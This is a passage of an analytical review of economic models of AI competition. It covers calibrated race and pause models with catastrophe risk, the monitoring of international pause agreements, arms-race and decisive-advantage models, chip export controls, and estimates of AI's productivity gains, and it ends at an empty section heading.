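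Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calibrates two models of AI rivalry in papers dated November 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers competing companies in one country, and *Agreements Have a Clock* covers two countries. Neither preprint has yet been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of its output.

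Most of the calibration targets come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes three companies whose AI has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly taking over if development runs at full speed. Strict regulation of risk cuts that chance to around 40 percent. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and called itself "highly uncertain" about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to align.

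### The takeoff period

Both papers cover a takeoff period, which starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over this period, at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^0.5

Here *K* is a lab's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share it uses for capability research. The rest goes to safety research and serving customers. Research productivity, *φ*, rises tenfold over the period because better AI speeds up AI research.

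At full speed, a lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and finishes in 18 months. Halving the research share raises this to only 22.1 months, because progress depends on the square root of research computing power and because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

The hazard rate is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

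The *h* term is the danger of using a system of a given capability, and it accumulates each month. The *k* term is the danger of building a stronger system, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however slow the gain. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both. A year of safety research at the full-speed share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

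Delay therefore exposes the world to existing systems for more months, but it also lets safety research get further before stronger ones arrive. The benefit is much larger at full speed in this calibration, but that result depends on how productive safety research is. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this productivity. He infers it from the 40 percent figure by assuming that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk that far, although the AI Futures Project gave the figure for a system of risk assessments.

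### When a lab stops speeding up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* defines the value of a month, *V*, as how much another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate summed over the whole takeoff period. At full speed, the cumulative hazard is 1.39, which implies a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and *V* is 8.3 percent a month. If all the labs took a month longer, the cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

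If one of *N* equal labs delays alone by a month, the cumulative hazard falls by only *V*/*N*, because each lab creates one *N*th of the hazard. The delay also lowers the lab's expected payoff in two ways. The payoff arrives later, which reduces its value by the monthly discount rate *r*, and rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. One lab wins the prize in a logit contest over arrival dates, in which each month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. If the prize makes up a share *π* of the industry's total value, the lower chance of winning reduces the lab's expected payoff by a further fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

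The lab settles on the speed at which the gain from another month's delay equals the cost:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives the racing condition:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The calibration has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half. The right-hand side is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A lab won't slow down unless another month of delay reduces the hazard by more than that.

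Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. When all the labs delay together, none loses ground to the others, and each benefits from the full reduction in hazard. They keep slowing down until *V* falls to the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month.

| Case | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
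|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts the harm its own research does to all three | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

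The 37-month figure comes from the paper's formula for arrival dates. More labs make the race faster, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but in this paper each extra lab brings its own computing power.

After 69 months, computing power has grown about 2,900-fold, so a research share of 0.06 percent, though it looks like a complete halt, is more than three times what a racing lab uses for capability research at the start. The common rule's timetable therefore requires computing power to keep doubling every six months for almost six years while labs use hardly any of it to build better systems, and investors might not pay for that.

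The common rule is also best only for the labs. Counting the labs' customers, who would wait years longer for better AI, would favour a faster pace, while counting the other victims of a catastrophe would favour a slower one.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan attributes most of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between the race and the common rule to the contest for commercial leadership. Removing that contest, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. But if each lab first counts all the harm its own research does, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap.

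The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm will accept three times as much danger for any private gain, including a better chance of winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 or 20 percent, depending on the order, for an average of 44 percent.

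Gan assumes the 50 percent research share, calculates the value of a month at that share, subtracts the 0.75 percent due to discounting and the shared hazard, and attributes the remaining 7.5 percent to the contest. None of these figures measures how competitive AI labs are, because the method would attribute heavy research spending to competition for the prize even if labs had another reason for it, such as doubts about the danger.

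The research share imposed on the model matters less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73 percent of one lab's computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts, though those uses include more than capability research. Refitting the model to a research share of 75 percent raises the chance of catastrophe in the race to 79 percent, while a share of 25 percent lowers it to 66 percent. Under the common rule, the chance is 6 percent in both cases.

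The assumed level of risk matters more. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no contest, however weak or strong, reproduces the 50 percent share, because discounting and the shared hazard already push labs above that share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reasonably replies that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an overall forecast. But labs act on the risk they perceive, and if their leaders put it at 10 percent, the model can explain the race without any contest.

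The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. If *κ* stays at 0.075 instead, labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research when the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months.

### One careful lab, audits and open publication

If only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one from a rule that binds everyone. The rivals slow down a little because the careful lab has almost no chance of winning. Each rival already has almost an even chance of winning the prize, so another month's head start adds about 2.3 percent to its expected payoff, compared with 2.5 percent before.

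Audits that do not limit speed do not slow the race either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026. Suppose audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The labs would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That drop is larger than one lab achieves by almost stopping, but a common rule with the same safety share would lower the chance to 4 percent. The model does not include how audits work, so it cannot show whether they would increase safety research fivefold.

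Complete openness would remove the race among these labs, because all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A lab's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the lab would have no reason to go faster than the common rule. Every lab would have to publish all its capability findings immediately, since a delay would give the publisher a head start and secret research would bring back the reason to race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

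### A country that slows down alone

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower country starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader:

d*F*_B/d*t* = own research + *δ*(*F* − *F*_B)

Here *F*_B is the follower's capability. Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month (10.6 percent in the calibration), so its effect shrinks as the follower gets closer. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests.

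For example, suppose a follower is 30 units behind and advances by 5 units a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. It is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower's own research keeps the same speed, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

where *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. With *u* = 4 and *δ* = 4/30, the follower needs about 12 months.

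Gan fits the follower in his model to the same lead and catch-up time. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The model matches these figures only if 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a share that nobody has measured directly.

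A leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Under the common rule for labs, with its research share of 0.06 percent, the follower would overtake after about 14 months. Open publication would probably leave even less time because it would speed up diffusion, and halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months.

When both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing power into safety, the chance falls to 29 percent, but the leader has lost its advantage by the end of the pause.

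Some domestic rules increase the global danger when a rival is racing. A cap on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent when Gan ignores the follower, but it raises the global danger from 80 to 97 percent when the follower is racing. The cap slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. A rule that limits capability research to 5 percent of computing power and requires 25 percent for safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global danger to 41 percent.

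The AI Futures Project prefers risk caps because they slow development late, when it expects the danger to be greatest. But it would loosen the cap if China sped up, whereas the cap in Gan's simulation stays fixed.

All these global figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect both countries. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until it also completes the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause by the leader is 94 percent instead of 29 percent.

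### What makes a mutual pause hold

A mutual pause of 12 months leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But a mutual pause can last longer, because neither country loses ground. The chance falls to 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month one. If the danger does not end with the first arrival, the chance of catastrophe is still 79 percent with a 24-month pause.

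*Agreements Have a Clock* uses a separate game, with payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, to test whether two governments would keep to such a pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over advanced AI is worth 4, and each country expects half of it unless one advances unopposed. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

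| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring gives a country a chance to discover the other's secret advance while it can still respond. If it does, it restarts its own programme, and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0.

Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce about a cheating country, and let *w* be the response window, the number of months in which a finding is still useful. Cheating goes undetected throughout the window with probability e^(−*mw*). A country does at least as well by complying if

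2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time.

Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring and gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will accept at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

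For two countries with the same payoffs, the general condition is

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

Here *C* is the payoff from a mutual pause, *R* is the payoff from a race, and *T* is the payoff from an undetected advance. The shorter of the two countries' windows is *w*, and *η* is the unit cost of monitoring. Racing remains an equilibrium even when the condition holds, because a country that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too.

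### Why time runs out

During a pause, the capability gap stays the same but computing power continues to grow, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster. The leader has to detect the cheating before the follower catches up, and the table shows how the time available shrinks during a planned 36-month pause. The figures assume that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and that a country can restart as soon as it finds a violation.

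| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

After month 18.9, the pause is worth less than racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. Anyone judging the agreement by the visible gap between the two countries would miss this.

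Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, when the planned restart is so close that cheating no longer has time to succeed. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement holds only until month 10.9, and the same happens if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If the countries agree that the follower will match the leader's safety research, the pause becomes safer and more valuable to both, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

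Gan's test case is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction, that includes a five-year pause by the United States and China. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars. That suggests monitoring would be cheap compared with the stakes, but there is no way to convert the dollar figure into Gan's cost of 27, an arbitrary number in units of national payoff.

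The AI Futures Project also worries that computing power accumulated during a pause could make AI advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. In Gan's model, freezing the growth of computing power would stop the leader's response window from shrinking.

### How far to trust the dates

The 32 percent detection rate deters cheating only because governments in the game care about average payoffs. If a government insisted on a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month even at the start. That would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

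The dates also assume a follower that depends heavily on diffusion. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window, so no agreement could start at the baseline monitoring cost. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If this window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

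Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6, even if it waits until the planned end of the pause to restart. If finishing first matters more than overtaking, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The game's risks are also much lower than those in the takeoff simulation, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. A country that stays paused while its rival advances gets at least zero, so it would not restart after catching its rival cheating, and monitoring would not deter cheating. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If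 racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so much less that the agreement fails within days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about five months.

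## Investment reactions and lasting national leads

The governments in Gan's game weigh a pause against a race. An older kind of model describes only how each country's spending reacts to its rival's. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, devised it in the first half of the twentieth century to study the build-up to war. Neither his model nor the main models of lasting economic leads and export controls include a catastrophe.

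### Richardson's arms race

If *x* is country A's spending and *y* is country B's, Richardson's equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The reaction coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's spending. The burdens *a* and *b* measure how strongly each country's own spending discourages it from spending more. The grievances *g* and *h* represent hostility or ambition that would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

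Country A stops adjusting when *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so an extra unit of spending by B eventually adds *k*/*a* to A's. B responds to that increase by adding *kl*/(*ab*) to its own spending. If this fraction is below 1, meaning *ab* > *kl*, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and spending settles at a stable level. If it is above 1, the rounds grow and spending rises without limit.

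If both countries have a reaction of 0.8, a burden of 1 and a grievance of 1, each would spend 1 without a rival. A country raises its spending to 1.8 when its rival spends 1, and to 2.44 when its rival spends 1.8. The increases shrink until both countries settle at 5. Halving both grievances lowers that level to 2.5, but raising both reactions from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it to 10.

Goodwill, which is a negative grievance, can stop an arms race even when the countries react to each other strongly enough to make the race unstable. With a grievance of −1 and a reaction of 1.2, two equal countries disarm if their arms levels start below 5 and arm without limit if they start above 5.

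The countries in Richardson's model have no goals, so the equations can't show whether either country gains from its spending or what a planner would choose. The firms in Weeds's patent race look ahead, but these countries respond only to what a rival is already spending. The race also has no finish or prize, so nobody can win it. Richardson thought the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

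*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, cites Richardson as an inspiration and simulates five countries month by month. Each country adjusts its investment by a random amount that depends on its own market share, rather than reacting directly to other countries' spending. Oddly, in the formula for returns, one more unit of investment cuts a country's return by 63 percent at a given level of development.

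A country "dominates" in this model when its return reaches a cap of one billion, so more than one can dominate in the same run. In ten runs, the United States dominates every time, China nine times and Germany seven times, while India and Russia never do. In six of the runs, three countries dominate. All five countries follow the same rules, so their results can differ only because of their starting values and chance. The widening gap between countries is built into those rules. Once a country's return passes 900 million, its development grows by 20 percent a month, while that of countries well behind it grows by 10 percent. The preprint also reports that −16 runs ended without domination, which it attributes to a small bug. The program probably subtracted all 26 cases of domination from the ten runs. Given these problems and the lack of any source for the model's constants, the results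 are not evidence about real countries.

### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a leading and a following bloc in a world where AGI can do any human work. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead is self-reinforcing, so that the gap keeps widening and the follower can't close it in any relevant period. The report assumes that AGI stays under control and does what its operators intend.

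The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (*x*), deployment (*z*) and hardware (*h*). Deployment means how widely each economy uses its AI. All gaps are in logarithms, so 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. In simplified notation:

Technology: d*x*/d*t* = *βz* − *cx*

Deployment: d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *δz*

Hardware: d*h*/d*t* = *μy* − *εh*

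The leader learns from using its AI (*β*), better AI spreads faster through its economy (*ρ*), and its higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*). The follower closes the three gaps at the rates *c*, *δ* and *ε*. If *c* is negative, the technology gap widens by itself, because better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research. Each equation also has a term for the leader's temporary head start.

The income gap is

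*y* = 0.3*κ* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

where *κ* is the gap in ordinary capital per person. If investment responds quickly, *κ* equals *x* + *z*, and so does *y*. If it responds slowly, *κ* moves towards *y* at the rate at which capital wears out. Slow investment delays a widening gap but can't stop it when hardware is plentiful.

With plentiful hardware, the gaps close if *cδ* > *βρ* and *c* + *δ* is positive. The first condition has the same form as Richardson's, with technology and deployment in place of the two countries. When the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run. In that case, if investment is quick, the main condition becomes *c*(*ε* − *μ*) > *βμ*.

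Sytsma illustrates the model with four scenarios. The table gives the long-run yearly growth of the logarithmic gap in each one, calculated from his settings with quick investment.

| Scenario | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: weak feedbacks, fast catch-up | −18% | −22% |
| Stable gap: moderate feedbacks | +13% | −2% |
| Flywheel: strong learning from deployment | +70% | +15% |
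| Intelligence explosion: the technology lead feeds itself | +14% | +20% |

In the stable-gap scenario, scarce hardware makes a widening gap shrink instead, halving in about 32 years. In the flywheel scenario, it slows the leader, but even at the slower rate, a 65 percent income lead grows to 100-fold in about 14 years. In the last scenario, scarce hardware helps the leader, because the leader reinvests so much that its hardware lead grows by itself.

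### What the simulations assume and find

Sytsma runs 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. Most parameters vary at random, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology catch-up, *c* | −0.50 to 0.30 | Ageing of research knowledge; forecasts of self-improving AI |
| Deployment catch-up, *δ* | 0.09 to 0.36 | Spread of smartphones |
| Hardware catch-up, *ε* | 0.10 to 0.37 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
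| Learning from deployment, *β* | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of technology on deployment, *ρ* | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Reinvestment in hardware, *μ* | 0.003 to 0.1 | From current cloud spending to a wartime effort |
| Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Yearly head start in each gap | 0 to 1 | Chosen to cover extreme cases |

The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. These are the results for the shortest and longest.

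| Head start and investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, below 100-fold at year 20 | 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, quick | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months, slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months, quick | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months, slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

About half of all the simulations end with a 100-fold income gap. With a gap that large, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's whole income. In the simulations where the gap widens but stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

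The range for *c* largely determines these shares. It makes the technology lead self-reinforcing in 62.5 percent of draws, or about 2,500 runs, and in this model a self-reinforcing lead always widens. The gap reaches 100-fold in 1,942 of those runs. It does so in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so, about 5 percent, and more than half of those 1,500 converge. For a reader who doubts that a technology lead would reinforce itself, the relevant share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap is therefore 5 percent rather than 50.

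The most extreme value of *c* also rests on a doubtful step. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would quadruple the speed of software progress, and assumes that an eighth of the extra progress becomes a lasting lead, which would widen the logarithmic gap by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies *c* by the size of the gap, so it matches that rate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 20 times as good, the gap in the model widens by 1.5 a year, three times what the estimate supports.

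Head starts can also be very large. If investment is quick and hardware is plentiful, an average draw that lasts 24 months gives the leader about seven times the follower's income before any feedback. Sytsma also notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

He then lets the follower act once the leader is five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. At medium strength, this prevents a 100-fold gap in 6 percent of the cases where the technology lead is self-reinforcing and in 68 percent of the others. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of third countries prevents it in 1 percent and 14 percent of those cases, respectively. Acting earlier often works better than imposing stronger restrictions. It is unclear,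 though, how a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income could deny it chips. In the case of American controls on China, the leader is restricting the follower instead.

### How economic threats work

Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) sketches a contest, not yet quantified, in which each country builds up its own chips, electricity, water and skilled workers while trying to degrade its rival's. Economists have formal models of this kind of pressure on a rival, though not specifically for AI.

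*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) studies a hegemon, a country that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships. Suppose a foreign firm buys American chips on credit and uses an American bank. The firm would gain 70 by refusing to pay for a full-sized chip order and lose 50 if the supplier then cut it off for good, so the supplier sells it less. It would gain 60 by cheating the bank and lose 100 if the bank cut it off. If cheating either one means losing both, the firm would gain at most 130 by cheating and lose 150, so the supplier can safely fill the whole order.

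The hegemon's power comes from the value of this arrangement to the firm. If the larger order is worth an extra 8 a year, the hegemon can demand concessions that cost the firm up to 8 a year. It can demand money, such as a mark-up on the price, or a change in behaviour, such as ending trade with the hegemon's rival. If another supplier could provide 5 of the 8, the hegemon could demand only 3. The most useful inputs for a hegemon are therefore widely used, highly valuable and hard to replace.

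Pressure on one country can also affect countries the hegemon can't pressure directly. In an example by Clayton and colleagues, Huawei's network equipment is more useful to each buyer when others use it too, so European firms that drop it under American pressure make it less attractive elsewhere. Something similar could happen to AI systems if developers prefer the platform most others use.

China can make threats too. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), by the same three economists, discusses Chinese threats to restrict rare earths alongside American pressure on allies to control technology exports.

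### What a chip control costs each side

Suppose losing access to foreign chips would cost a country 50, and developing its own would cost 20. It will develop them if it thinks the chance of being cut off is above 40 percent. A ban makes the loss certain, so the country will develop its own chips. If the seller instead charges a mark-up that costs the country 10, it will keep buying unless it expects a ban to follow. Carrying out a threat can therefore end the dependence that made the threat effective. Maggiori (2026) frames the targeted country's problem as a trade-off between economic security and the gains from trade.

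American policy on Nvidia's H200 chip resembles a mark-up combined with a quantity limit. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing sales to China case by case, capping them at half of domestic sales and imposing a 25 percent tariff on each shipment, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* in Tech Policy Press.

In the working paper *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) model the effects of damaging a rival's chip industry. They find that partly sabotaging foreign semiconductor production would lower American real income, while comprehensive sabotage would raise it by moving production and improving the terms of trade. Partial sabotage presumably leaves Americans buying foreign chips at higher prices. The result concerns income, so it doesn't settle whether a partial control is worthwhile for security.

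Controls seem to slow China's chipmaking. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports of equipment shortages and low yields of usable chips there. The effect on AI is less certain, because developers can partly replace computing power with better software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an argument that scarcity may even speed up Chinese progress, because engineers learn to use chips more efficiently. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) notes that the debate has moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

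The best evidence on substitutes comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that relied on restricted goods with firms that relied on goods the rule narrowly excluded. The affected firms raised research spending by 49 percent and patenting by 41 percent. However, a firm that patents more may still be unable to make the missing product, and advanced chips are probably harder to replace than most of the goods restricted in 2007.

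Technology controls also reduce sales for firms in the country that imposes them. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, report that Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, and cite a Federal Reserve estimate that chip controls cut the market value of American firms by more than $150 billion. They expect smaller markets to reduce research and propose tax credits to compensate. The evidence on research is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. Chipmakers that already sell all they can produce lose little in the short run, though Bloomfield and Gordon argue that lost markets still affect long-term plans.

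In Sytsma's stable-gap scenario, these effects can offset each other. With scarce hardware and quick investment, the gap slowly closes. If a control by the leader lowers the follower's hardware catch-up rate from 15 to 10 percent a year, the gap instead widens by about 1 percent a year. It closes again if the follower's extra research raises its technology catch-up rate from 15 percent to more than 20, or if lost sales cut the leader's reinvestment rate by more than about 14 percent. Nobody has measured these rates well enough to say which effect would be largest for AI.

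### When a wider lead adds danger

In a model without catastrophe, a policy succeeds if it widens a country's lead with little loss to that country. Suppose a chip control raises the leader's chance of reaching AGI first by 10 percentage points, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second. The control is worth 8 to the leader. Now add a catastrophe that would reduce the leader's payoff by 1,000. If the control prompts the rival to reduce its safety efforts and raises the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, its value falls to −12. If the leader instead uses its longer lead for safety research and lowers the chance by 2 points, the value rises to 28.

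Sytsma states that his report doesn't judge whether dominance is good or bad, so the omission matters mainly when readers treat a lasting lead as the goal. In his simulations, 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps involve a self-reinforcing technology lead, the kind of process that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum associate with a loss of human control. The runs that look most decisive in an economic model may therefore be the most dangerous.

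Which way the risk moves depends partly on how hostile the rival is, as in the model by Stafford and his co-authors.

The effect of a longer lead also depends on how the leader uses the extra time. A longer lead over a foreign rival allows a delay for safety research, but the competing labs in Gan's calibration would have little reason to delay without a common rule.

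## Task-automation studies and growth models without catastrophe

Sytsma's simulations assume AI that can do any human work and project how long one bloc's lead would last. Most economists who study AI instead estimate how much it will add to a single economy's output, and how soon. They leave out rival countries, but their estimates are the best available guide to the size of the economic prize that race models assume.

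### Counting tasks

The task approach treats production as a long list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or unloading a lorry, each with its share of total cost. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain is roughly

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up small improvements in different parts of an economy.

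The best-known application is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025; working paper 2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He judged that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of tasks by value, and that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for roughly a quarter of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4 percent, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent over the decade. The cost saving is based on experiments in which AI typically cut an hour's work to about 45 minutes. It is smaller than the time saving because wages are only part of what a task costs.

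Acemoglu lowered his estimate of the productivity gain to just over half a percent because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks with clear right answers. GDP rises by more, about 1 to 1.5 percent, because firms also invest more.

Acemoglu has kept to this forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports his estimates of a 0.55 percent productivity gain and about 5 percent of tasks affected. In a more recent essay, he again expected about 1.5 percent of extra GDP in ten years and called his 5 percent figure "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*. Inc. Russia reports that he concedes AI models have improved faster than he expected, but sees few applications that firms can easily adopt. He compares AI with electricity, which only half of factories and homes used in the 1920s,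 although central power stations had opened in London and New York in the early 1880s.

### The same formula with other inputs

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and reached a much higher forecast. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework but assumes that AI affects more occupations, and more strongly.

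The AI developer Anthropic published a far larger estimate in January 2026, based on how people used its Claude models. The table follows a comparison in the blog post *AI Economics* (2026).

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted | Those GPT-4 could do in principle | Those people brought to Claude |
| Share of the wage bill | 18–19% | 18–20% |
| An hour's work with AI takes | About 45 minutes | About 6 minutes |
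| Share of those tasks that firms automate | About a quarter | All |
| Extra productivity growth per year | 0.06 points | 1.8 points, or 0.7–1.2 after adjustments |

The two estimates cover nearly the same share of work. If AI saves 90 percent of the time on 19 percent of the wage bill, the total gain is about 17 percent, or 1.7 points a year over a decade, close to Anthropic's unadjusted figure. The 17 percent total is about 26 times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. Dropping his adoption filter accounts for a factor of about four, and the larger saving for a factor of about six.

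Both savings figures have weaknesses. Acemoglu's come from experiments in 2022 and 2023, with models that are now several generations old. Anthropic's come from conversations that users chose to start, presumably about work they expected Claude to do well. Estimates based on time saved also assume that workers use all of that time productively. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, cites studies in which people using AI worked longer hours or produced poor material that needed correcting.

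### Evidence from firms and national statistics

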